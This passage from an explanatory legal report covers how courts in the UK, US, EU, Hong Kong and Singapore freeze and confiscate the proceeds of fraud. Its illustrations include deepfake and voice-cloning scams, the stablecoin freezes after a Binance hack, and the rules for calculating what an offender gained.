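Beynon also describes a new principal objective for Part 2 of the Act, which is to deprive the defendant of the benefit from crime so far as the defendant's means allow. Courts and receivers must use their powers in the way they consider most likely to achieve this. The objective prevails if it conflicts with the authorities' general duty to use the Act to reduce crime.

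Defendants who flee are a particular problem in fraud because many can work anywhere with a laptop. Under the earlier law of England and Wales, the High Court could make an order against an absconded drug trafficker. The explanatory notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* record that the Act gave the Crown Court this power over absconders convicted of, or charged with, any crime.

Section 27, headed *Defendant convicted or committed* (2015), applies when a court has convicted the defendant, either before or after the defendant absconded. The prosecutor must apply to proceed, and the court must think it appropriate. Before the section was amended to include the words "before or after", Charles Okedare absconded ahead of his trial for conspiracy to defraud. The court convicted him in his absence and made a confiscation order for £29,050.62 against his interest in the family home. He argued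 that the Act gave no power over someone who had fled before trial. According to *No bar to confiscation for absconders* (2014), a note by the law firm Brett Wilson, the Court of Appeal upheld the order through "a fairly roundabout interpretation" of section 28. Parliament amended section 27 the following year.

Section 28 covers a defendant who has absconded and has been charged but not convicted or acquitted. Parliament originally made prosecutors wait two years after the defendant absconded, but reduced this to three months in 2015. Because the order can reach lawful property without a verdict, the Act adds safeguards. The prosecutor must take reasonable steps to contact the defendant, anyone the order is likely to affect can address the court, and the criminal lifestyle presumptions don't apply. If the defendant is later tried and acquitted, the court must discharge the order on application.

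An absconder may also lose the right to a lawyer at the hearing. In a judgment on the earlier law, published by the National Archives, the Court of Appeal relied on a House of Lords ruling that a defendant who absconds from trial gives up the right to legal representation. The judges thought the same would apply to confiscation, so a hearing could continue when the defendant had left the lawyers without instructions.

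These sections do not help against an organiser whom investigators know only by a wallet address, because prosecutors cannot charge an unidentified person. They also work only if the absconder has assets within the court's reach.

### Taking traced property under Part 5

Civil recovery is the main route for larger sums when there is no one to convict. The National Crime Agency or another enforcement authority brings the claim against whoever holds the property. The property must be worth at least £10,000, and the authority has to prove its unlawful origin only on the balance of probabilities. The authority can follow stolen money into a flat or a share portfolio, and it can claim the stolen part of a mixed account. A person who bought the property in good faith, for value and without notice of its origin can keep it.

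The authority does not have to prove who committed which fraud on which day. In *Director of the Assets Recovery Agency v Green* (2005), the High Court held that the authority must still set out the kind of unlawful conduct that produced the property. Showing that someone lives expensively without an obvious income is not enough. In a voice-cloning case, bank records, recordings and statements from several victims might establish the kind of conduct even if the caller's identity is unknown.

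Civil litigation can be expensive, and the prospect of paying a wealthy opponent's costs can discourage an authority from starting a claim. According to Beynon's guide, section 190 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 sets new rules on costs in civil recovery.

Account forfeiture is quicker and suits mule accounts. It takes place in a magistrates' court and applies to balances of at least £1,000. After the police have frozen the account, the court can forfeit the money if it is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the money came from unlawful conduct or is intended for it. A senior officer can also issue a forfeiture notice, and if nobody objects in time, the money is forfeited without a hearing. This is useful when the account is in the name of an invented person, who cannot object. If the account is in the name of a real customer whose identity was stolen, that person needs to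 receive the notice, since they may know nothing about the account.

Parliament extended the approach to cryptoassets with powers that took effect in April 2024. Officers can seize cryptoassets or apply to freeze a wallet held with a provider connected to the United Kingdom, and a magistrates' court can then order forfeiture. Unhosted wallets are harder to deal with because officers generally need the keys. Similar procedures cover cash and some valuables, including precious metals, so the police can use them against a courier carrying a victim's banknotes or gold.

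None of these powers lets the state take substitute property. If the mule has sent the father's money abroad and the account now contains only wages, the state needs a conviction and a confiscation order to take those wages.

### The American choice

US federal law has a similar division. Criminal forfeiture is part of the sentence. The prosecutor must give notice of it in the indictment and, after a conviction, prove it on a preponderance of the evidence, the equivalent of the balance of probabilities. Courts commonly order the defendant to pay a sum of money equal to the proceeds. If the defendant has spent the proceeds, hidden them or moved them beyond the court's jurisdiction, the government can take other property of the same value, such as a car the defendant bought with honest money.

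In civil forfeiture the government sues the property itself, so cases have names such as *United States v. Approximately 127,271 Bitcoin*. Prosecutors in Brooklyn filed that case in October 2025, when the bitcoin was worth about $15 billion. They alleged that it came from fraud and laundering by Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group in Cambodia. They had also charged Chen, who was then at large, but the government had control of the bitcoin.

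The government again has to meet the preponderance standard, and an innocent owner has a defence. A court may refuse to hear a claimant who is deliberately avoiding a related criminal prosecution. Civil forfeiture ordinarily requires tracing, with a limited exception for cash and bank accounts. The government can take identical funds from the same account without proving that they are the funds from the offence, but it normally has to sue within a year. The exception helps when a launderer has run thousands of small payments through one account, but it doesn't cover the launderer's house.

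Civil forfeiture has been controversial partly because some jurisdictions let law enforcement agencies keep what they take. UNODC reports the criticism that this gives police an incentive to bring weak or aggressive cases.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1260* (2024) sets minimum rules for confiscation in criminal proceedings in every member state except Denmark and Ireland. Its list of offences includes laundering and certain frauds involving non-cash payments, but not ordinary fraud. Ordinary fraud is covered if the offenders commit it within a criminal organisation, which in EU law requires more than two people. A lone voice-cloner who persuades a father to make a bank transfer may therefore fall outside the confiscation rules unless national law goes further or the prosecutor also charges laundering. The rules on tracing assets are wider and cover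 any offence with a maximum sentence of at least a year.

The directive requires several kinds of confiscation:

- Value confiscation follows a conviction, including one in the defendant's absence. States may limit it to cases where they cannot take the proceeds themselves.
- Extended confiscation must be available too. One indication that property came from other crimes is that it is out of proportion to the convicted person's lawful income.
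- Confiscation without a conviction applies when proceedings have begun but cannot continue because the suspect is ill, has absconded or has died, or because a limitation period shorter than 15 years has expired. The court must be satisfied that a conviction would otherwise have been possible.
- Confiscation of unexplained wealth is available when the other measures are not. The property must have come to light in a criminal investigation, and the court must be satisfied that it came from conduct within a criminal organisation that was liable to produce substantial economic benefit.

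The earlier EU rule, whose text appears in Better Regulation's *Value confiscation* (2001), let states exclude sums under €4,000. The new article on value confiscation has no such exception, which could matter for voice-cloning frauds that take a small amount from each of many victims.

It is less clear how far the rule on confiscation without a conviction extends to substitute property. The rule refers to the property covered by the ordinary rules, which include property of corresponding value, but it also requires the court to find that the property comes from the offence or is linked to it. An absconder's honestly earned savings can count as property of corresponding value, but they are hard to connect to the offence. States can avoid this problem by convicting absconders in their absence, which makes value confiscation available.

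Only the rule on unexplained wealth is likely to help when the organiser is unidentified. If investigators find a wallet containing a scam centre's takings, a court could confiscate them without proof of individual frauds, but it would still need enough evidence to connect them with a criminal organisation.

The 25 states bound by the directive had until 23 November 2026 to change their laws. It is unclear how many did so in time, and the Commission's report on implementation is not due until November 2028. Italy met the deadline. According to NT+ Diritto's *Confisca, recepita la direttiva Ue* (2026), a decree in force from 31 October extended value confiscation to the instruments of crime, allowed confiscation from third parties who knew what they were receiving, and set up a dedicated service to manage cryptoasset wallets.

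Germany shows that a state with developed confiscation law can still run close to the deadline. *Die neue strafrechtliche Einziehungsrichtlinie der EU* (Bittmann, 2026) was already analysing the justice ministry's draft in January. The Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states, raised no objection in May, according to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1260* (Bundestag, 2026). The Bundestag passed the legislation on 24 September, but *EU-weite Abschöpfung von ergaunertem Vermögen soll leichter werden* (Knauth, 2026) reported that it still needed the Bundesrat's consent because the states' prosecutors would have to secure the assets.

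### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong, where the Arup fraud took place, relies mainly on value-based confiscation. Under the Organized and Serious Crimes Ordinance, a court can order a person convicted of a listed offence, such as fraud or money laundering, to pay the value of the proceeds. The proceeds must total at least HK$100,000, roughly £10,000. The court can also make an order if a defendant has died or absconded after proceedings began.

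The laundering offence covers anyone who deals with property knowing, or having reasonable grounds to believe, that it represents the proceeds of a serious offence. In *HKSAR v Yeung Ka Sing, Carson* (2016), the Court of Final Appeal held that the prosecution need not prove that the property was the proceeds of crime. This makes it easier to convict the holder of a Hong Kong account that received money from a deepfake fraud overseas.

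Hong Kong has no general equivalent of British civil recovery, although it has narrower forfeiture powers for drug money and terrorist property. If the police find stolen money but have no defendant, the victim will often have to sue for it. The revised FATF standard on confiscation without a conviction may put pressure on Hong Kong to add a wider power.

Singapore's main confiscation statute is the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992. After a conviction for a serious offence, a court can order the offender to pay the value of the benefits. If a person has held property out of proportion to their known income and cannot explain it satisfactorily, the court presumes that it came from crime. For confiscation purposes, the Act can treat an absconder as convicted if the evidence, unrebutted, would justify a conviction.

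Amendments in 2023 allowed Singapore to convict people who launder money rashly or negligently, which should make it easier to convict mules who claim they asked no questions. Singapore also has a practical way to return traced property without a confiscation order. The police can seize the property during an investigation, and a court can later order its return to the person entitled to it. A 2024 statute made it easier for courts to deal with property seized from suspects who have left the country. A victim whose money stops in a Singapore account may therefore be more likely to recover it without a conviction than one whose money stops in Hong Kong.

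### Confiscation without conviction and the presumption of innocence

Critics object that the state can use these routes when it lacks the evidence for a conviction, so someone whom no court has found guilty can lose property because a judge thinks it probably came from fraud. A lower standard of proof also means more mistakes, and a person who lent an account in good faith may find it hard to show where the money came from. *Confiscation of the Proceeds of Corruption and Serious and Organised Crime* (Flowers, Barnard and colleagues, 2023) observes that states have adopted broader forms of confiscation because they recovered so little, and that the line between the defendant's rights and the state's has become harder to draw.

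Courts have generally held that the presumption of innocence applies to criminal charges, and that a claim to recover the proceeds of crime is not a criminal charge. In *Gale v Serious Organised Crime Agency* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a recovery order made on the civil standard of proof, even though a Portuguese court had acquitted David Gale of drug trafficking. In *Gogitidze v Georgia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the civil forfeiture of property linked to a former deputy minister, treating it as preventive or compensatory rather than punitive. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), when it allowed the civil forfeiture of a dealer's guns after a jury had acquitted him.

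This answer is strongest when the order takes only property that came from the fraud. Nobody has a good claim to keep the father's £10,000, so returning it does not punish the holder. But the holder still suffers if the court is wrong, and calling the proceedings civil does not improve the evidence.

In *Geerings v Netherlands* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the presumption of innocence where the Dutch courts had ordered a man to pay over the supposed gains from thefts of which they had acquitted him, without showing that he had ever held those gains. In *Todorov v Bulgaria* (2021), it found that several forfeitures violated property rights because the national courts had not adequately linked the assets to criminal conduct. An authority that relies on a suspect's wealth alone therefore runs a real risk of losing.

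Section 28 of the British Act is harder to defend as merely returning proceeds, because its orders can take an absconder's lawful property before any verdict. It is justified instead by the defendant's choice to avoid trial and the right to have the order discharged after an acquittal. That reasoning would not cover a defendant who left the country without knowing about the charge, so the prosecutor's efforts to contact the defendant matter.

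The EU's rules on unexplained wealth have met the same objection. The European Parliament's *Revision of the directive on the freezing and confiscation of proceeds* records that the Czech Chamber of Deputies criticised these rules, and the general use of extended confiscation, when the Commission proposed them. The final directive gives affected people the right to have a lawyer, see the file and challenge the evidence in court, and it allows authorities not to confiscate unexplained wealth when doing so would be manifestly unreasonable. It does not set a standard of proof beyond requiring that the court be satisfied, so the protection may differ considerably between countries.

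## Freezing the money before it leaves reach

A fraud suspect who controls the money before trial has time to spend it, hide it or send it abroad. According to FATF, the confiscation rate is "extremely low" for assets that the authorities did not first secure.

Confiscation by value only eases the problem of money moving out of reach. A caller who has spent the father's £10,000 may have to sell a car to pay the order. But if nothing stops the caller from selling the car before the hearing and spending that money too, there may be nothing left to count in the available amount. If the court decides the caller has hidden the money, it can still set the order at £10,000, but the order brings in nothing unless someone finds the money or the caller chooses to pay. In practice, an order usually recovers about as much as the authorities froze beforehand.

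The measures below run roughly from fastest to slowest. Investigators often use a quick one to gain time for a more lasting one.

| Measure | Who acts | Legal test | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank recall | The victim's bank asks the receiving bank to return the money | Mostly banking rules and contracts; the receiving bank may want its customer's consent or an indemnity | Until the receiving bank returns or releases the money |
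| Suspension of a transaction | A financial intelligence unit | Reasonable grounds to suspect a link with laundering or another crime | Usually days, in some countries weeks |
| Police request through INTERPOL | Police in the victim's country ask police where the money is | The law of the country that receives the request | Depends on that country's powers |
| Stablecoin freeze | The company that issues the coin | The issuer's own terms, or a court order | Until the issuer lifts it |
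| Account or wallet freezing order (UK) | A magistrates' court, when the police or another agency apply | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or is intended for it | Ordinarily up to two years |
| Restraint order (England and Wales) | The Crown Court, when a prosecutor or accredited financial investigator applies | Suspected benefit from crime and a real risk that the assets will disappear | Until the case ends or the defendant pays, unless the court discharges it earlier |

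### The first hours and days

The FBI advises victims to ask their bank, as soon as they notice the fraud, for a recall and a hold harmless letter or letter of indemnity. The letter typically commits the sending bank to cover the receiving bank's losses if the return turns out to be a mistake. Without that promise, the receiving bank may refuse because it owes the balance to its own customer. A recall also fails if the money mule has already emptied the account.

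American victims can also report the fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which has a team that works with banks to freeze recent transfers. The cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026) reports that the team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. The FBI's figures for transfers within the United States are $507 million of $833 million, or 61%, which implies a rate of about 53% for transfers abroad. Most of these victims probably noticed the fraud quickly. The $679 million is only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses that complainants reported that year.

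A financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, can often stop a payment without going to court first. FATF added this power to its standards in 2023, partly because of scams that use instant payments. The procedure varies by country. In the United Kingdom, a bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money asks the unit at the National Crime Agency for consent, and the unit has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the transaction for another 31 calendar days, and a court can extend that period.

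*Increasing FIU Effectiveness in the Asset Recovery Process* (Egmont Group, 2025) describes the practice of the group's members, financial intelligence units around the world. Tracfin, the French unit, can postpone a transaction for ten days, but it first asks the court whether it will request a seizure. It also has a special procedure for fake international transfer orders less than 48 hours old, which would suit a fraud like the one against Arup. An EU directive that member states must apply by July 2027 limits suspensions to ten working days, but a state can allow longer if its unit also traces or freezes criminal assets.

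Latvia lets its financial intelligence unit freeze assets for 40 days and, in some cases, 45 more. FATF reports that investigators or prosecutors went on to seize 98% of the assets that the unit froze between 2018 and 2023, which came to more than €1.5 billion. The long period probably helps, though the unit may also freeze assets only in strong cases.

Money is harder to freeze once it is abroad. Of the 59 financial intelligence units that the Egmont Group surveyed, 24 could not freeze money at a foreign unit's request. Elsewhere, a freeze of three or ten days can run out before a formal request for seizure arrives, and the bank then releases the money. Some requests fail because they describe the crime vaguely or don't say the matter is urgent. Others fail because the receiving country requires proof of a link to one specific offence, which is difficult if the account holds money from many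 frauds.

Freezes are short mainly so that suspects don't learn about an investigation. The Egmont Group doubts that such secrecy matters in most urgent requests from abroad, where the aim is to save the money. That seems right for deepfake fraud, since a fraudster who has just robbed a company expects the company to notice. A longer freeze, with notice to the account holder and a right to challenge it in court, would usually protect the victim better than a short secret one.

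Police can also use INTERPOL's I-GRIP system to ask each other to stop criminal payments in ordinary currencies and cryptoassets before they have prepared a formal request for mutual legal assistance. Hiru News (2026) reports that Singapore and Oman used it after fraudsters posing as a supplier tricked a commodity trading firm into sending US$6.6 million to Oman. According to Fintech News Singapore, the fraudsters had swapped two letters in the supplier's email domain. The firm paid on 29 April 2026 and learned of the fraud the next day, and the authorities recovered all the money with help from HSBC and the United Arab Emirates. But I-GRIP only carries the request, which fails if the police who receive it have no power to hold the money or if the account is already empty.

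### The Singapore case of March 2025

The best-documented recovery after a deepfake fraud took place over five days. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars, sets out the events:

- **24 March:** A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer contacted a finance director at a multinational company on WhatsApp and invited him to a video conference about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer then phoned him about the need for secrecy, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement.
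- **25 March:** The fraudsters brought the conference forward to that day. On Zoom, the director met a deepfake of the chief executive, among others.
- **26 March:** The director sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. It was a money mule account, and the fraudsters moved more than US$494,000 of the money to Hong Kong.
- **27 March:** The fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. The director realised what had happened and alerted HSBC, which immediately notified the police's Anti-Scam Centre.
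- **28 March:** The Hong Kong police withheld everything that had reached accounts there. The Singapore police seized the remainder, just over US$5,000, from the mule account.

The fraudsters exposed the scam by asking for more money after one day. Without that second request, the director might not have noticed for weeks. The money was also still in bank accounts, and the two police forces already worked together through FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam centres that seven jurisdictions had set up in October 2024.

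Hong Kong's police can stop a bank from releasing suspected funds by issuing a "letter of no consent", which refuses consent for the bank to deal with them. A bank that deals with the funds anyway risks prosecution for money laundering. The Court of Final Appeal upheld the practice in *Tam Sze Leung v Commissioner of Police* (2024), although account holders have argued that it amounts to a freeze without a court order.

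When the police report a "recovery", the victim may not have the money back yet. The Singapore Police Force explains in its scam statistics that the term refers to money its officers have frozen.

The authorities secured a smaller share of the money in a larger fraud the following year. Between 13 and 17 April 2026, a Singapore firm sent US$36.3 million to fraudsters after its chief executive took a call from someone posing as the group's chairman. The police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore, but about US$26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong, where the authorities secured more than US$11.1 million in bank accounts and cryptoasset wallets (Singapore Police Force, 2026). Together, the two seizures come to about 57% of the loss. The payments were spread over several days, so the fraudsters had longer to move the earlier ones.

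Across many cases the share is lower still. The Star's *More than 130 arrested in Singapore in transnational scam crackdown* (2026) reports on an operation in ten countries and territories between March and May 2026. Police investigated scams with losses of about US$752 million, froze nearly 102,000 bank accounts and seized more than US$161 million, about 21% of the losses.

### What a stablecoin issuer can stop

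The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDT or USDC can often freeze coins even in an unhosted wallet by blocking the wallet's address, which stops the owner from sending them. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in *FATF Publications* (2026), notes reports that stablecoins are the most popular cryptoasset in illicit transactions, so this power matters for fraud generally.

A theft from the cryptoasset exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 showed that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds far faster than an ordinary court application would allow. Hackers linked to North Korea took about $6.36 billion, most of it within about 20 minutes. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts Tether's eventual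 total at more than 1.5 billion USDT.

The hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Neither asset has an issuer that can freeze it. A fraudster who expects a freeze can therefore use software to exchange stablecoins for ether automatically as soon as a victim pays. A stablecoin issuer also has to learn of the fraud in time to freeze the money. Binance could identify the receiving wallets at once, but the father who paid a cloned voice may not know that his money became a stablecoin.

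Fast freezes can also harm other people. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the hackers did not own all the wallets the issuers targeted. Someone who had innocently received stolen coins could lose access to their own coins, and would initially have to persuade a company rather than a judge to restore it. An issuer's freeze doesn't transfer ownership. Further recovery may need both tracing and legal action, according to Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs, cited in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

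### Account freezing orders and restraint orders

In the United Kingdom, the quickest court order for a mule account is usually an account freezing order. The police can apply to a magistrates' court for one without charging anyone or identifying the fraudster. The court must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is recoverable property (property obtained through unlawful conduct) or that someone intends to use it for such conduct. The law firm Irwin Mitchell notes in *POCA reform in 2026* that agencies like these orders because they are relatively quick to obtain and they preserve the money during an investigation. Wallet freezing orders work similarly.

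These orders often come too late, because officers have to find the account and get to court before the mule withdraws the money. They also require suspicion about the money itself, so they cannot normally freeze a mule's wages, however strong the case against the mule.

Under sections 40 and 41 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the Crown Court can make a restraint order forbidding a person to deal with any realisable property, including property the person owns lawfully and tainted gifts that other people now hold. The order can also cover assets the prosecutor has not yet found and property the person acquires later.

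The scope is this wide because the defendant may have to use any asset to pay the eventual confiscation order. Before trial, a restraint order can therefore stop a defendant from selling even a car bought with honest wages. Without it, the defendant might have too little left to confiscate by the time the court made the confiscation order.

An applicant can ask a judge for the order without telling the suspect. During an investigation, the court needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has benefited from criminal conduct. Once the person is charged, the court needs reasonable cause to believe that they have. Anyone affected by the order can apply to change or discharge it, and the court can allow money for reasonable living expenses. A person who knowingly breaks the order is in contempt of court.

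Since 29 June 2026 the court must also find a "real risk" that the suspect will dissipate the assets (spend, hide or move them) without an order. 7BR's *The Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note from a barristers' chambers, explains that the amended section lists factors for judges to consider, and that other planned changes to restraint are not yet in force. One factor is the nature of the property. Irwin Mitchell describes the amendment as codifying and clarifying the existing approach, so it may make little difference in most cases.

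FATF warns countries against setting too high a bar for proving the risk that assets will be moved out of reach. In an impersonation fraud, the prosecutor can often point to money that left a mule account within hours or to accounts under false identities. The risk is harder to prove if investigators waited a year to apply and the suspect knew about the investigation but sold nothing. A house also takes longer to sell than money takes to transfer, although the owner may be able to borrow against it.

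A restraint order needs a named suspect, so the authorities cannot get one if they have only a wallet address. Even with a suspect, the order binds people and cannot by itself stop a transfer from an unhosted wallet. A suspect on bail, or a friend with a copy of the keys, could move the coins in breach of the order. FATF therefore recommends that the authorities seize cryptoassets by moving them to a government-controlled wallet. To restrain a villa abroad, the prosecutor needs help from a court or authority in that country.

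Freezing lawful property before a conviction can seriously harm a suspect who turns out to be innocent, since a business may not survive two years without its money. FATF says that a provisional measure should be no more restrictive than the confiscation order that might follow. So a suspect who allegedly gained £10,000 and owns a £300,000 house should be able to sell the house if enough of the price stays frozen to cover a possible order.

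### Why American courts freeze less

US federal courts can freeze the proceeds of a wire fraud before trial, but generally not substitute property, such as a car the defendant bought with legitimate money. The government can take the car only after a conviction, and by then the defendant may have sold it. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia and neighbouring states used to let prosecutors freeze substitute property before trial, until it abandoned this position in *United States v. Chamberlain* (2017).

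Congress has made a partial exception for banking and health care offences, where a court can freeze property of equivalent value. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Luis v. United States* (2016). Prosecutors accused Sila Luis of a health care fraud worth about $45 million, most of which she had allegedly spent. They obtained a freeze on her remaining $2 million, including money with no connection to the alleged crime. The Court held that the government could not freeze untainted money that she needed to hire a lawyer of her choice. It had already decided in *United States v. Monsanto* (1989) that a defendant has no similar right to pay a lawyer with the proceeds of crime.

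The 2002 Act took a harsher approach to defence costs. As passed, it barred suspects from using restrained money, even lawful money, to pay for defending the criminal case, leaving them to rely on legal aid. Such a rule keeps more money available for a confiscation order, but it also means an accusation can deprive someone of their chosen lawyer. FATF's revised standard, which extends to property of corresponding value, is closer to the British position.

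American prosecutors therefore have more reason to trace the stolen money itself. Tracing works well for cryptoassets when tracers can follow them from the victim's wallet, and it makes an early freeze by an issuer especially useful.

### The US announcement of 12 November 2026

Two weeks after the Binance theft, the US Department of Justice announced that courts had authorised it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets (*Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea's Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Companies in the industry had already frozen $2.7 billion of the roughly $6.3 billion that the hackers took (Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026). A senior official at the department said that the authorities had stopped about half of the theft, but $2.7 billion is about 43% of the total.

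The same announcement covered FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that is closer to deepfake fraud. The hackers used accounts stolen from earlier victims to invite people in the cryptoasset industry to fake Zoom or Teams meetings. They played recordings of past victims to make the meeting seem well attended, and in some cases they used deepfakes of prominent people in the industry. They then faked a technical fault and offered a "fix", which installed malware that let them steal the target's cryptoassets. They also recorded the target's webcam for use against the target's contacts.

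FaceStealer took more than $400 million in 18 months. In response, the department announced the seizure of cloud infrastructure, and the FBI obtained a warrant to seize more than 900 webcam videos of victims. These steps may prevent further thefts, since the hackers used the videos to deceive new targets, but they do not secure any money. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a freeze of any FaceStealer proceeds.

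The difference probably has more to do with timing than with effort. Binance lost billions in one evening and could report the wallets immediately. FaceStealer's victims lost smaller sums over a year and a half, sometimes months apart, and the FBI has not been able to identify the first victim. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig's publication that the North Korean group behind the Binance theft usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the FaceStealer hackers did the same, most of the cryptoassets had probably changed hands long before the FBI seized the servers.

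Launderers are also making it harder to trace the money the issuers missed. The tracing company Elliptic found that those handling the Binance money had created worthless tokens and traded them through decentralised exchanges, which run on software without a company holding customers' funds. The launderers put the stolen assets into a shared pool and withdrew other assets from it, so no payment passed directly between the wallets that held the stolen assets and those that received the new ones. A prosecutor who wants to freeze the withdrawn assets as proceeds would have to prove that the trades were a sham.

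## Calculating what each offender gained

A freeze preserves a suspect's assets, but after a conviction the court must still decide how much the defendant owes. It first calculates the defendant's benefit, because the confiscation order cannot exceed that amount, however rich the defendant is.

An invented case illustrates the calculation. Two organisers, A and B, ran a ring that cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took £2,000,000 from the victims between January 2024 and February 2025. A and B chose the accounts that the victims paid into and controlled the money together. The ring spent £200,000 on software, callers and money mules, and A and B each kept £900,000. One of the mules, C, received £315,000 from victims in a bank account in C's name. C sent £300,000 of it to a wallet that A and B controlled and kept £15,000. An English court has convicted A of conspiracy to defraud and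 C of money laundering. B is abroad.

The Crown Court calculates A's and C's gains separately. For each, it establishes whether the defendant has a criminal lifestyle, which conduct therefore counts, what the defendant obtained from that conduct, and how much that was worth.

### Criminal lifestyle and the conduct that counts

If a defendant has a criminal lifestyle, the court counts the benefit from all their criminal conduct, not only from the offences in the case. Under section 76 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the conduct can have taken place at any time, and conduct abroad counts if it would have been an offence in England and Wales. An earlier scam that A ran from a call centre in another country could therefore increase A's benefit, even if nobody there prosecuted it.

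A has a criminal lifestyle because the conspiracy lasted more than six months and A gained at least £5,000 from it. C has one because converting criminal property is a laundering offence that is enough by itself, whatever the sum. In *Regina v Fazal* (2009), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had let someone else pass the proceeds of a fraud through his account. Both the account holder and the person paying in the money were converting it.

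Since 29 June 2026 the court has considered the matter only if the prosecutor asks, and the prosecutor must make the choice clear in the written statement that sets out the case for confiscation. According to the explanatory notes that the UK Parliament published with the bill, the change is meant to make better use of investigators' and prosecutors' time. In A's case the prosecutor may well not ask, because a benefit of £2,000,000 is probably already more than A owns, and months of work on A's older finances would not bring in any more money for now.

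The reform lowers the number of convictions that show a course of criminal activity to three, and it lets an offence count even if the defendant only intended to benefit from it. Suppose a caller rings three parents in their children's voices. Two hang up and the third pays £10,000. If the court convicts the caller of all three frauds, all three count towards the test. But the £5,000 minimum still applies to what the defendant obtained, so a caller who failed every time does not meet the test.

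Lawyers disagree about the starting dates. 7BR says that neither the lower number of convictions nor the rule on intended benefit applies to conduct before 29 June 2026. Schedule 21 to the Crime and Policing Act 2026 supports this only for intended benefit, and Beynon reads it the same way. On that reading, three successful frauds from 2025 are enough at a hearing today.

### The presumptions, and whether they are fair

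Once the court has found that the defendant has a criminal lifestyle, section 10 of the 2002 Act requires it to assume that everything transferred to the defendant in the six years before the proceedings began came from crime, as did everything the defendant has held since the conviction. The court must also assume that the defendant paid for everything in those six years with the proceeds of crime, and that no one else had an interest in the property when the defendant obtained it.

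Suppose A's bank statements show deposits of £80,000 in 2022, two years before the ring started. The prosecutor does not have to link them to an offence. Unless A shows that the money came from a legitimate source, such as an inheritance, A's benefit rises to £2,080,000.

According to the explanatory notes, judges had interpreted the exception for a serious risk of injustice narrowly and ordinarily used it only to prevent double counting. For example, if A received £30,000, spent it on a car and still owned the car, a court that applied every assumption mechanically could count the money received, the spending and the car separately, for a total of £90,000.

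Since 29 June 2026 the court has had to consider all the circumstances when it assesses the risk of injustice. It must give appropriate weight to any evidence of the risk and to the defendant's explanation for having no documents. This could help a mule who spent years doing casual building work for cash. Under the earlier, narrower test, he might have told the truth and still lost, because without payslips an honest worker can look much like a launderer.

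The main objection to the presumptions is that they are hardest on people with informal finances. A salaried defendant can print six years of payslips, but a street trader or someone who borrows from relatives often has no comparable records. The £5,000 minimum is also low, since one successful call in a cloned voice can bring in more than that. The Law Commission recommended raising the minimum with inflation, but the UK *Government response to the Law Commission's review of confiscation* (2023) rejected this because the people consulted could not agree on a better figure.

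The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* justify the regime on the principle that offenders who give reasonable grounds to believe they live off crime should have to account for their assets. The defendant also knows where the money came from, while the prosecutor has to guess. This reasoning is strong for A, since someone who ran a fraud for 14 months probably had a criminal income. It is much weaker for C, because one conviction for lending an account is little evidence of how C paid the rent five years earlier. Prosecutors can now spare someone like C by not asking for the presumptions, but that protection depends on the prosecutor's choice.

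### What it means to obtain money

Benefit depends on what the defendant obtained, but in a fraud ring several people handle the same money. The House of Lords dealt with this problem in 2008 in two cases it heard together, *R v May* and *Jennings v Crown Prosecution Service*.

May was the driving force in a VAT fraud whose takings went to companies that he and others controlled together. The judges compared this to paying the money straight into a joint bank account and held that May had obtained all of it. Lord Bingham set out principles for later courts. Benefit is the total value of the property obtained, with no deduction for expenses or payments to accomplices. A person ordinarily obtains property by owning it, alone or jointly, which usually means having the power to dispose of it or control it, for example by directing a payment to someone else. Couriers and custodians who work for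 a fee and have no interest in the property are unlikely to have obtained it.

Jennings worked for a company that carried out advance fee fraud, in which victims pay up front for something that never arrives. The Court of Appeal had held that he obtained the takings if he contributed more than trivially to getting them. The House of Lords rejected that test, because someone can contribute a lot to a fraud without obtaining the proceeds. Lord Bingham reasoned that taking from defendants what they never obtained would amount to fining them.

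On these principles A obtained the whole £2,000,000. Victims paid into C's account because A and B directed them there, so A obtained that money too, including the £15,000 that C kept as a fee.

Lower courts have often mistaken an important role for a large benefit. In *R v Clark* (2011), the defendant ran a storage business that packed stolen luxury cars into containers for shipment to East Africa. The trial judge called him an essential cog in the conspiracy and set his benefit at the value of 54 cars, £1.5 million, which led to an order for £769,768.90. The Court of Appeal quashed the order because Clark had held the cars for other people, as a haulier does, and the judge had not found that he owned them jointly or shared in the sales. It sent the case back to the Crown Court to reassess the benefit.

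The judgment reviews several earlier decisions that correspond closely to jobs in a voice-cloning ring:

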